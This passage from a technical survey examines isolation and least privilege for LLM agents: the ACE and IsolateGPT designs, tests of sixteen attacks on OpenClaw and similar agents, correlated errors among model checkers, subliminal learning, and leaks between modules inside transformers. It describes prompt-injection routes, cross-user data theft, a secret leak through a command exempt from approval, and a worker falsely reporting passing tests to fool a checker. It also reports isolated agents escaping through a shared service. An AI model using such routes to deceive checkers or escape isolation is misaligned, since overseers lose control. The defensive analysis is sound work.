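- An app's output stopped the task before the rival app had run.
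- An app's output made the hub report an inflated fare for the rival.
- An app's description persuaded the planner to leave the rival out altogether.

So Quick Ride could again change Metro Hail's fare, even though the two apps ran in separate processes. The process isolation worked as intended, but the hub was a common mechanism that both apps could influence through language.

Li and colleagues' own system, also called ACE, begins with a planner that receives only the user's request. The planner isn't given a list of the user's installed apps, so to summarise a document, for example, it invents two generic apps, a document loader and a text summariser, and specifies the type of data each takes and returns. It then writes a short program that calls them in order. As in CaMeL, the planner finishes before anything untrusted comes in, but ACE also treats the apps' descriptions as untrusted.

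The next stage finds real apps to do the work of the invented ones. It considers each installed app separately, so one app's description can't affect how another is assessed. If several combinations would work, ACE selects one that needs fewer privileges, for example one that needs access to files and the network over one that also needs control of the system. Before anything runs, ACE checks the labels on the data, for example to stop bank details from reaching an email app that lacks clearance for financial information.

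ACE runs each app in a container, an environment with its own restricted view of files and the network. All messages go through a central program that checks their types. An app's output goes to the next step as data and never enters the context window of the planning models.

None of InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks made ACE call an app that the attacker wanted. This follows almost directly from the design, since the attacks arrive in an app's output, which the planning models never read. The result confirms that the implementation works but is little evidence of how ACE handles other kinds of attack. A developer could still describe an app falsely so that ACE chooses it for a job it is built to do badly.

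With its best combination of models, ACE completed 75.2% of the tasks. Most failures occurred because it didn't match the planner's generic app to the right real one. ACE handles only one request at a time and relies on users to label their data correctly. Li and colleagues leave out attacks that break out of a container or use side channels, so the leaks through shared hardware that led Chrome to adopt Site Isolation remain a problem for ACE too.

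### Four agents and sixteen attacks

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) classifies agent failures by the boundary where isolation first breaks. The boundary may be between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, its reasoning and its actions, one agent and another, or the whole system and its environment. IsolateGPT and ACE concentrate on the tool boundary. Agents that people install on their own computers have to maintain isolation at more of these boundaries at once.

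The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. It can read email, edit files, run commands and install extensions called skills. Within about six months, researchers had catalogued more than 100 vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents by comparing their parts with those of an operating system:

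| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system |
|---|---|
| Language model | User |
| Agent runtime, the software around the model | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| Context window | Memory |
| Files | Storage |
| Gateway for incoming and outgoing messages | Network |
| Timed and recurring tasks | Scheduler |

The language model corresponds to an operating system's user because the rest of the system shouldn't trust it. A good kernel limits the damage when an attacker tricks a user into running a malicious program. An agent's runtime should likewise limit the damage when an attacker tricks the model.

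In many current agents, the model's control loop, the tools and the code that manages memory and files all run with the same permissions, and some of the security rules exist only as sentences in the prompt. The comparison with operating systems is loose for skills, because a skill is mostly a description of how to achieve something. The model decides which tools to call as it carries out the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different occasions.

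Besides OpenClaw, Pirch and colleagues tested IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in sandboxes; Nanobot, whose core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw inside a restricted container. They used the recommended settings and an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. Each test began from the same clean copy of a virtual machine, and a monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent did to the system. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table shows how many attacks of each kind succeeded, leaving out those that did not apply to an agent:

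| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the agent | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
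| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed every test. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven, though Nanobot was exposed to more attacks. Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's attention to security for its result, but it did well partly because it lacked some of the features that the attacks needed. The totals are only a rough ranking, because an agent fails one test if it will fetch any web page, which many users would want it to do.

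The sandbox results are more informative. Three of the agents had a sandbox, which stopped 13 of the 15 attacks on the host computer and the agent's own settings. Sandboxing is ordinary operating-system technology. It works on agents, as it does on browsers, because the kernel enforces the limits regardless of their input.

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One stole data that another user had given to the agent, and the other made the agent send messages to people outside the conversation. A sandbox can't prevent the theft, because both users' data is inside it. The first version of Chromium had a similar gap, since it protected the user's disk but didn't protect web sites from one another. The remedy for agents would be a separate context window and workspace for each user, with something other than the model keeping them apart. None of the four agents had this. An agent needs it only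 if it serves more than one person, such as a family or an office.

Nanobot's small core improved security less than a microkernel's does. Pirch and colleagues observe that moving functions out of the core improves security only if those functions also lose privileges. Moving them without removing their privileges makes the code tidier but leaves it able to do just as much damage.

### Why least privilege is harder for agents than for apps

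A sandbox needs a policy, and the developer of a phone app can write much of it in advance because the app has a fixed purpose and fixed code. An Android developer selects permissions from a list, the user can see the chosen permissions at installation, and a reviewer can compare them with what the code does. An agent has no fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as effectively creating many programs on the fly, so nobody can inspect the code beforehand to see which permissions it needs.

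In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and say that the job is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may not use anything else in the account. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent has to read the discussion and no longer needs to write. The software could safely erase the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request alone, but the agent would lose everything it has learned. If the software keeps the context, it has to set the new permissions while that context contains text from strangers.

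The issue might also list another issue as a dependency. A helpful agent would read that one too, although this means acting on untrusted text. Forbidding this will frustrate users, but a policy that allows it has to limit how far the agent can go.

Users also state their wishes in ordinary language, which a reference monitor can't enforce directly. A program can't apply "Don't share sensitive data" until someone specifies which data is sensitive and who may see it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes software that translates such sentences into formal rules and checks that the two agree on every decision. But the paper concedes that no automatic check can be certain, because the original sentence is ambiguous. If a language model writes the rules, that model becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor correctly denies access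 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

Even a clear policy has to apply at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five:

- which tools the model can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- the details of the request, such as a recipient or an amount
- how much of the result goes back to the model
- how much authority the agent can pass to another agent

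A mail agent could satisfy the first two and still send a message to the wrong person.

The enforcer also needs to receive actions in a form it can evaluate. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click might open a page or transfer money. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, checks the web requests that clicks produce rather than the clicks themselves, because an agent can change something on a site only by sending the site a request. For agents that run commands on a computer, the set of possible actions has no clear limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets through a command that its developers had exempted from human approval. They had required approval for many commands that could send data out, but had missed this one.

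Agents don't make up for loose permissions by being careful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, even though a more limited one would have been enough.

In one respect, though, agents should be easier to restrict than people. A company can't rewrite an employee's permissions for every task, so it assigns them by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company can set an agent's permissions task by task, because each task arrives as text that software can use to calculate them. An agent can't misuse a password it was never given, however clever it is. The argument is good when a company can describe the task precisely, such as refunding a particular order. For open-ended requests, the right permissions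 are harder to calculate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the scope of a task can be ambiguous, and that a prompt may be manipulated to request more than the user intended.

### The case for relying on the model

Given these difficulties, a developer might prefer to train the model to resist manipulation and leave out most of the isolation. This keeps the agent flexible and avoids much of the engineering and extra running time. A well-trained model can also judge things that permissions don't cover, such as whether an email to the right person has the wrong contract attached.

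Evidence suggests that better models help. When Pirch and colleagues repeated their 16 attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five succeeded. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more authority than a task required. Errors in which it exceeded that authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%.

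Pirch and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of their attacks. This understates the improvement in OpenClaw, but they did not adapt their prompts to the stronger models there, as a real attacker would have done. On IronClaw, where they made some effort to adapt them, the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple prompt injection changed its answer. GPT-5.5 went through the steps of the same theft but redacted the secret in its reply. The runtime had given the model access to the secret, so the user's privacy depended on the model choosing to redact it.

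Progress between models wasn't steady either. On OpenClaw, 11 attacks worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training can greatly reduce successful attacks but argues that it shouldn't be the only protection. The same model may behave differently when it runs again, and a small change in the input can produce a forbidden action. Adding a second model as a guard gives limited extra protection, because an attacker can optimise one part of an input against each model. A reference monitor checks the requested action without relying on the model's interpretation. Developers can also examine its rules and tighten them predictably. If they remove a permission and change nothing else, the monitor will still block everything it blocked before, which retraining a model can't guarantee.

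The two approaches cover different failures, and agents need both. But for actions that would be disastrous even once, such as handing over a company's signing keys, a low failure rate isn't good enough, and the agent shouldn't have permission to take them.

A more worrying objection is that sufficiently capable models will break out of whatever contains them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, supposedly isolated agents communicated through a service they shared, and went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete isolation and denies that it shows containment is impossible. That is a fair reading, but it is hard to find every indirect route through a large, general-purpose service before a capable agent does. Anderson wanted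 a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and any service that isolated agents share has to meet the same standard. If it can't, each agent needs its own copy, with no connection to the others.

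## Separate AI services that run the same model

Suppose an online shop uses three AI services to maintain its software. A planner reads bug reports and writes tasks. A worker edits a copy of the code to carry out each task. A checker reads each change and approves or rejects it, and an ordinary program installs only approved changes. Each service has its own process, permissions and context window, but all three run the same language model.

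The process boundaries provide substantial protection here. The worker can't write to the checker's memory, so it can't turn a rejection into an approval. The worker also has no password for the live site and no tool for installing code. The kernel records which process sent each approval, so the worker can't pose as the checker. If an attacker takes over the planner through a malicious bug report, they gain only the planner's permissions.

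Now suppose the task is to accept returns within 30 days. The worker counts the days in the server's time zone, so some customers abroad lose part of their last day. The checker doesn't account for customers' time zones either and approves the change. The bug goes live even though every service stayed within its permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to give each user a private copy of a library, but every copy has the same bugs. Similarly, separate copies of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, keep AI services from interfering with each other but leave them with the same blind spots and dispositions, such as a tendency to accept confident code comments as true. The boundaries between the services also don't control the content of permitted messages.

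### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and a fault goes live only if both miss it. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. If the misses are independent, the second checker misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all faults get through. If the second checker instead misses 60 of those 100, 6% get through. Each checker still misses 10% of faults overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

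For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the general formula is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. In the 6% case, ρ is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.56.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers relied on independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set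 so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests that eight programs failed, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

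Programmers who had never met made the same mistakes. Four assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is false when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero.

The result started a long dispute. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. He and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had skipped this process and measured a casual classroom exercise. They also objected that the program was small and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

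Knight and Leveson answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had isolated their programmers as UCLA had, and their versions failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They argue that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification also dictated some of the algorithms, which left less room for variety.

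Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it, and the teams used a method close to UCLA's.

Knight and Leveson were right that the versions did not fail independently, but they never claimed that voting was useless. Groups of three versions failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version, so voting prevented most failures. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have expected a system about 40 times as reliable as the real one.

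### Language models make the same mistakes too

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a smaller percentage reduction than among the students' programs.

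The pattern also appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade another marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, a problem the shop's checker shares.

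The shared errors of the strongest models closely match the 6% example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula above, two such judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The errors of smaller open-weight models were less correlated, at 0.20, but these models were right only 66% of the time, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of questions. The stronger models are still the better choice, but multiplying their error rates greatly underestimates how often two of them are both wrong.

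Copies of one model have more in common than those judges, which came from three companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. If missed faults were correlated as strongly as the same-model errors, two copies that each miss 10% of faults would both miss about 9%, so the second would catch very few of the faults the first missed. This estimate is pessimistic for code review, because a checker can do more than answer the same question again.

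### Valid messages can mislead

The checker has to read what the worker sends, so the process boundary must let those messages through. The kernel can guarantee that a message came from the worker and arrived unaltered, but not that it is true. The worker might report that all 412 tests passed after running them on an old version of the code. A worker that an attacker has taken over through prompt injection might add a comment to the code saying that the security team has already approved this part. An attacker with access to the same model can test different wordings beforehand, and a wording that gets past their copy may well get past the checker.

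Developers have three main ways to limit this:

| Control | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Malformed or incomplete messages | False values, and anything in a free-text field |
| Narrow type, such as a number or a choice from a short list | Instructions and persuasive text | A wrong number or choice |
| Independent check against the code or the outside world | False claims that the check covers | Faults that nobody thought to check for |

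IsolateGPT uses fixed formats between apps, and the shop could do the same. If the worker can report test results only as two whole numbers, for passes and failures, the report has no room for a hidden instruction. Software can also reject a report whose numbers don't add up to 412, but this check would still accept a false report of 412 passes and 0 failures.

The code itself can't have such a narrow type, because it must be able to express whatever the task requires. The shop will run that code, so the worker can't meet Bernstein's standard for untrusted code.

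To check the work independently, the checker, or better still an ordinary program, can run the tests on a clean copy of the code, so a false report from the worker doesn't affect the result. But if the same model wrote the code and the tests, both may leave out time zones.

*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a checker can improve on the work of an identical model. The checker can focus on particular claims instead of the whole task, look up evidence the worker never consulted, and follow a list of checks written by people. If the shop's list had included "try dates in several time zones", the checker would probably have caught the bug. The improvement comes from new information, which a separate process doesn't provide by itself.

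### Subliminal learning

Services can also pick up each other's dispositions through training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
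2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same base model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. The base model chose them in 3.1%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference for cats chose them in 2.9%.

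Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its residual stream, even when the task is to write numbers. This slightly changes which numbers it writes. As the student learns to imitate them, it acquires a similar vector. The two models represent concepts in the same way, so this vector makes the student favour cats too. Training a different model on the same numbers may not make it favour cats.

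Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some, but it was much weaker. Among students that chose the target animal more often than every comparison student did, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed.

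The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the prompt in the final test differed from the one used in training. It also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the adapter isn't essential, but not every trait will necessarily spread this way.

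Subliminal learning happens during training, which adjusts the student's weights to imitate the teacher. These experiments don't show that the worker could change a running checker, whose weights are fixed, by sending it lists of numbers. The shop would be at risk if its developers trained the checker on the worker's past output. A process boundary wouldn't help, because the developers would be carrying the data across it. A filter for suspicious content could also miss the trait, as it did in the experiments. The developers could keep each service's output out of the others' training data, or build the checker on a different base model.

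### The case for a different base model

A different base model would also share fewer of the worker's errors. Drexler's argument against collusion in Comprehensive AI Services depended on components with varied knowledge and histories, which copies of one model don't have. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit for voting among programs written by 12 models. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model had written the whole group, the figure fell below 30%.

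There is also some direct evidence for checkers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may just have been a better reviewer. Song also lacked the original output of the same-model reviews, so the result needs a cleaner replication.

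Models from different companies can make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. For some problems, there may be no suitable critic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems.

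A more varied group can also be less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The shop would be safer letting either of two checkers block a change and having a person settle disagreements. This keeps a correct objection from being lost when only one checker raises it, but someone has to spend time on every false alarm.

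A second model would have other drawbacks for the shop. If it comes from an outside provider, another company sees the shop's code. The shop's developers have to maintain prompts and permissions for two models, and an update to either can change which faults both miss. If the only affordable alternative is a much weaker model, it may not be worth using. The cheapest outside reviewer in Song's experiment did no better than a fresh copy of the original. Before paying for a second model, the shop could plant known faults in its code and count how many both checkers miss.

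## The residual stream: why a network's modules have no protection boundary

The online shop's planner, worker and checker run in separate processes, but the modules inside the model they share have no such separation. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. All of these modules read and change the residual stream, a vector that the network keeps for each token and updates from layer to layer.

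### One vector for every module

A module takes the current vector x, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

x_next = x + f(x)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences of this rule in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the modules have added so far. A module reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product. The stream itself does no processing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

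Anderson wanted every access to pass through a single checkpoint. The residual stream comes close to this, but it only adds in what each module writes and has no way to reject a write.

It is also hard to say what a checkpoint would protect. A page table can deny access to location 41,000 because that number always refers to the same piece of memory. Positions in a residual stream are numbered too, but the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. For example, a stream might have two coordinates, with module A writing only to the first and module B reading only the second. Rotating the whole stream by 45 degrees and adjusting every matrix to match leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes A's writing direction from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and B's reading direction from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). A now alters both coordinates and B reads both, yet B still receives nothing from A, because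 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.

A rule that kept A away from the second number would allow the first version and forbid the second, although both do the same thing. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the stream has no "privileged basis". Modules are separate if they use different directions, which depend on the weights.

### Modules that erase each other's output

Information stays in the stream until another module removes it, and space is limited. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 neurons for every dimension, too many for each neuron to have its own. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some modules perform "memory management" by reading what an earlier module wrote and adding its negative to the stream to free the space.

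Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a small four-layer model. They tracked how much of one early attention head's output remained in the residual stream. Almost all of it survived until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7%. To test the cause, they hid the early head's output from those six heads. About 91% of it then survived that layer's attention heads, compared with 12% normally. They studied only one head in one model, so their result doesn't establish how common erasure is.

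Larger models show a weaker and more general effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. A cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew during it. They suggested that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones.

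Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a more mundane explanation. In many current models, each neuron of a feed-forward layer has a gate, and a closed gate lets through a small negative multiple of the neuron's input instead of zero. Most of these neurons write roughly in the direction they read, so thousands of closed gates together shrink whatever is in the stream. The closed gates shrank the previous layer's output less than they shrank the same layer's output for a different token, so the effect wasn't specific to the previous layer's output. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed the negative part of the gates during further training of a small Qwen model, its average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with ordinary gates.

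Their account is better supported, because the cancellation disappeared along with its supposed cause. Under either account, a module cannot stop other modules from changing what it wrote, so which one is right makes little difference for protection.

### What one module receives from another

Suppose A computes a list of numbers a and adds W_out·a to the stream, where W_out is A's writing matrix. If the stream held x₀ before, it now holds x₀ + W_out·a. A later module B multiplies the stream by its reading matrix W_in and gets:

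W_in·(x₀ + W_out·a) = W_in·x₀ + (W_in·W_out)·a

The product W_in·W_out therefore measures what B receives directly from A. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights" because they act like a direct connection even when many layers separate A and B. If A writes along (1, 0) and B reads along (0, 1), the product is 0 and B receives nothing directly from A. If B reads along (0.1, 1) instead, the product is 0.1 and B receives a tenth of A's output.

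Anyone with the model's weights can calculate these products without running the model. *Talking Heads* applied a similar analysis to two language models and predicted known interactions between attention heads from the weights alone. It also found that trained models send particular information through narrow sets of directions that act as channels between layers. So networks do develop internal separation, which researchers can partly map.

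However, the product is zero only if training made it so. Training tends to weaken a harmful link, but nothing forces the link to exactly zero or keeps it there if it becomes useful in a later round of training. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, which guarantees that the product can't change while the model runs, but this guarantee covers only the direct link.

A third module, C, can relay information from A to B even though W_in·W_out is zero, if it sits between them, reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0, 1). GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which makes 192 steps. Any combination of the 190 steps between the first and the last could form a relay, so there are 2¹⁹⁰ possible routes, or about 10⁵⁷. Most carry almost no information, but there are too many to check one by one. Even checking the matrices along every route wouldn't be enough,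 because what C passes on also depends on the input.

Information-flow control would also cause label explosion here. Nearly every module reads nearly everything, so after a layer or two every number would have every label.

### A sum has no authors

Later modules receive only the total of what earlier modules wrote to the residual stream. If the stream holds two numbers and the total is (2, 1), module A may have written (2, 0) and module B (0, 1), or A may have written (2, 1) and B nothing. Infinitely many other combinations give the same total.

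If the second number is supposed to mean that B, a checking module, has approved something, then in the second case A has forged the approval, and later modules can't detect this. An operating system prevents this kind of forgery by keeping records that programs can't write to, such as Dennis and Van Horn's lists of capabilities. A residual stream has no such protected records, so writing the right numbers is enough to gain the authority they represent. A secret pattern shared by A and B would not fix this, because the modules between them read the same vector and could copy the pattern.

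Unlike its modules, the people running the model can record what each module wrote before it is added to the residual stream, so they know which module contributed what. They still may not know what effect each contribution had. A common shortcut for estimating a module's effect multiplies its output directly by the matrix that scores possible next tokens. Janiak and colleagues gave their model a sentence about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the". By the shortcut's estimate, an early attention head raised the score of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same. The head was not using the sentence, and later heads were erasing most of what it wrote.

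### The leak through normalisation

Suppose designers reserve part of the stream to avoid the relays and forgeries. In a stream of four numbers, only A may write to the first two, only B may write to the last two, and B's reading matrix ignores A's half. Information from A still reaches B, even though the product W_in·W_out is exactly zero.

The reason is that a module in a modern transformer doesn't read the raw stream. The network first rescales it, which keeps training stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual method, called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square:

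RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

(The method also multiplies each number by a learned constant, which the example leaves out.) B's half of the stream holds (1, 1) throughout:

| A writes | Whole stream | Root mean square | B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.71 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (7, 7) | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 5 | (0.2, 0.2) |

B's reading has fallen to a seventh of its former value, although nothing in B's half has changed. If B's numbers are always (1, 1), one can even use its reading r to calculate how strongly A wrote, because the squares of A's numbers must add up to 4/r² − 2. For r = 0.2 that is 98, or 7² + 7². One can't recover signs or directions this way, since (7, −7) would have given the same reading.

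This closely resembles Lampson's covert channel through the machine's speed, because in both cases information travels through a shared resource that exists for another purpose. Timing measurements are noisy and may need many repetitions, but the network's rescaling is exact apart from rounding and happens before nearly every module.

Models learn to use this channel during training, without being designed to, because it lowers their error. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to near zero. These neurons have little direct effect on the output, but they make the whole vector longer. The final normalisation then shrinks everything else, which makes the model less confident in its prediction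 without much changing which token it ranks highest. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activity while holding the normalisation scale fixed. Fixing the scale removed a large part of the effect for the six suspected neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen ones. Similar neurons turned up in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found further directions that seem to work the same way through RMSNorm.

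Designers could close this particular leak by normalising each half separately, which in the example would let B read (1, 1) whatever A wrote, or by removing normalisation altogether. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each normalisation step in GPT-2 models of four sizes with a fixed scale, one step at a time, retraining briefly after each. The models predicted text only slightly worse, although the largest went badly wrong on a very small number of unusual passages. In the medium-sized model, switching off the three main confidence neurons no longer had any effect, and the model had become overconfident. The shortcut for estimating a head's direct effect, which had been off by about half the true size in GPT-2 Small, became exact. The study covered only GPT-2 models, which are old and small by current standards.

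### Three hard limits in transformers

Transformers do have some limits that no module can override, because the software running the network enforces them.

| Limit | What it separates | What remains connected |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Earlier tokens from the influence of later ones | Later tokens read all earlier ones, and modules at the same token share a stream |
| Weights fixed at zero | One module from another's direct output | Routes through third modules and shared normalisation |
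| Separate batch entries | Requests that a server processes together | All modules within one request |

The *causal mask* applies to attention, the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. When a head works on token 50, the software gives tokens 51 onwards a weight of exactly zero, whatever the head has computed. If a developer's instructions come first in the context window and a stranger's email comes after them, the email can't change the vectors for the instructions. But this doesn't stop prompt injection, because the model chooses its next word at the end of the text, where its heads read both the instructions and the email.

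*Weights fixed at zero* cut a connection permanently if the developer's software resets them after every training step. This is the only one of the three that can separate two modules working on the same token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes transformers built by hand for theoretical work, in which each layer writes only to positions that are still zero, so no layer overwrites another. But every layer can read everything that earlier layers wrote. The method also needs a new set of positions for each result, and large trained models don't have positions to spare.

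*Separate batch entries* keep customers' requests apart. A server runs many requests through the network at once for efficiency, but each has its own set of vectors. RMSNorm averages only within each token's vector, so a large value in one request doesn't shrink the numbers in another. In some mixture-of-experts layers, however, requests can affect each other by competing for an expert's limited capacity. Requests also share the weights and the hardware, so the leaks that troubled browser makers still apply.

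Like page tables, the causal mask and the separation between batch entries limit which data a computation can reach. They apply equally to every module and do not limit what one module can do to another.

### Designs with several streams

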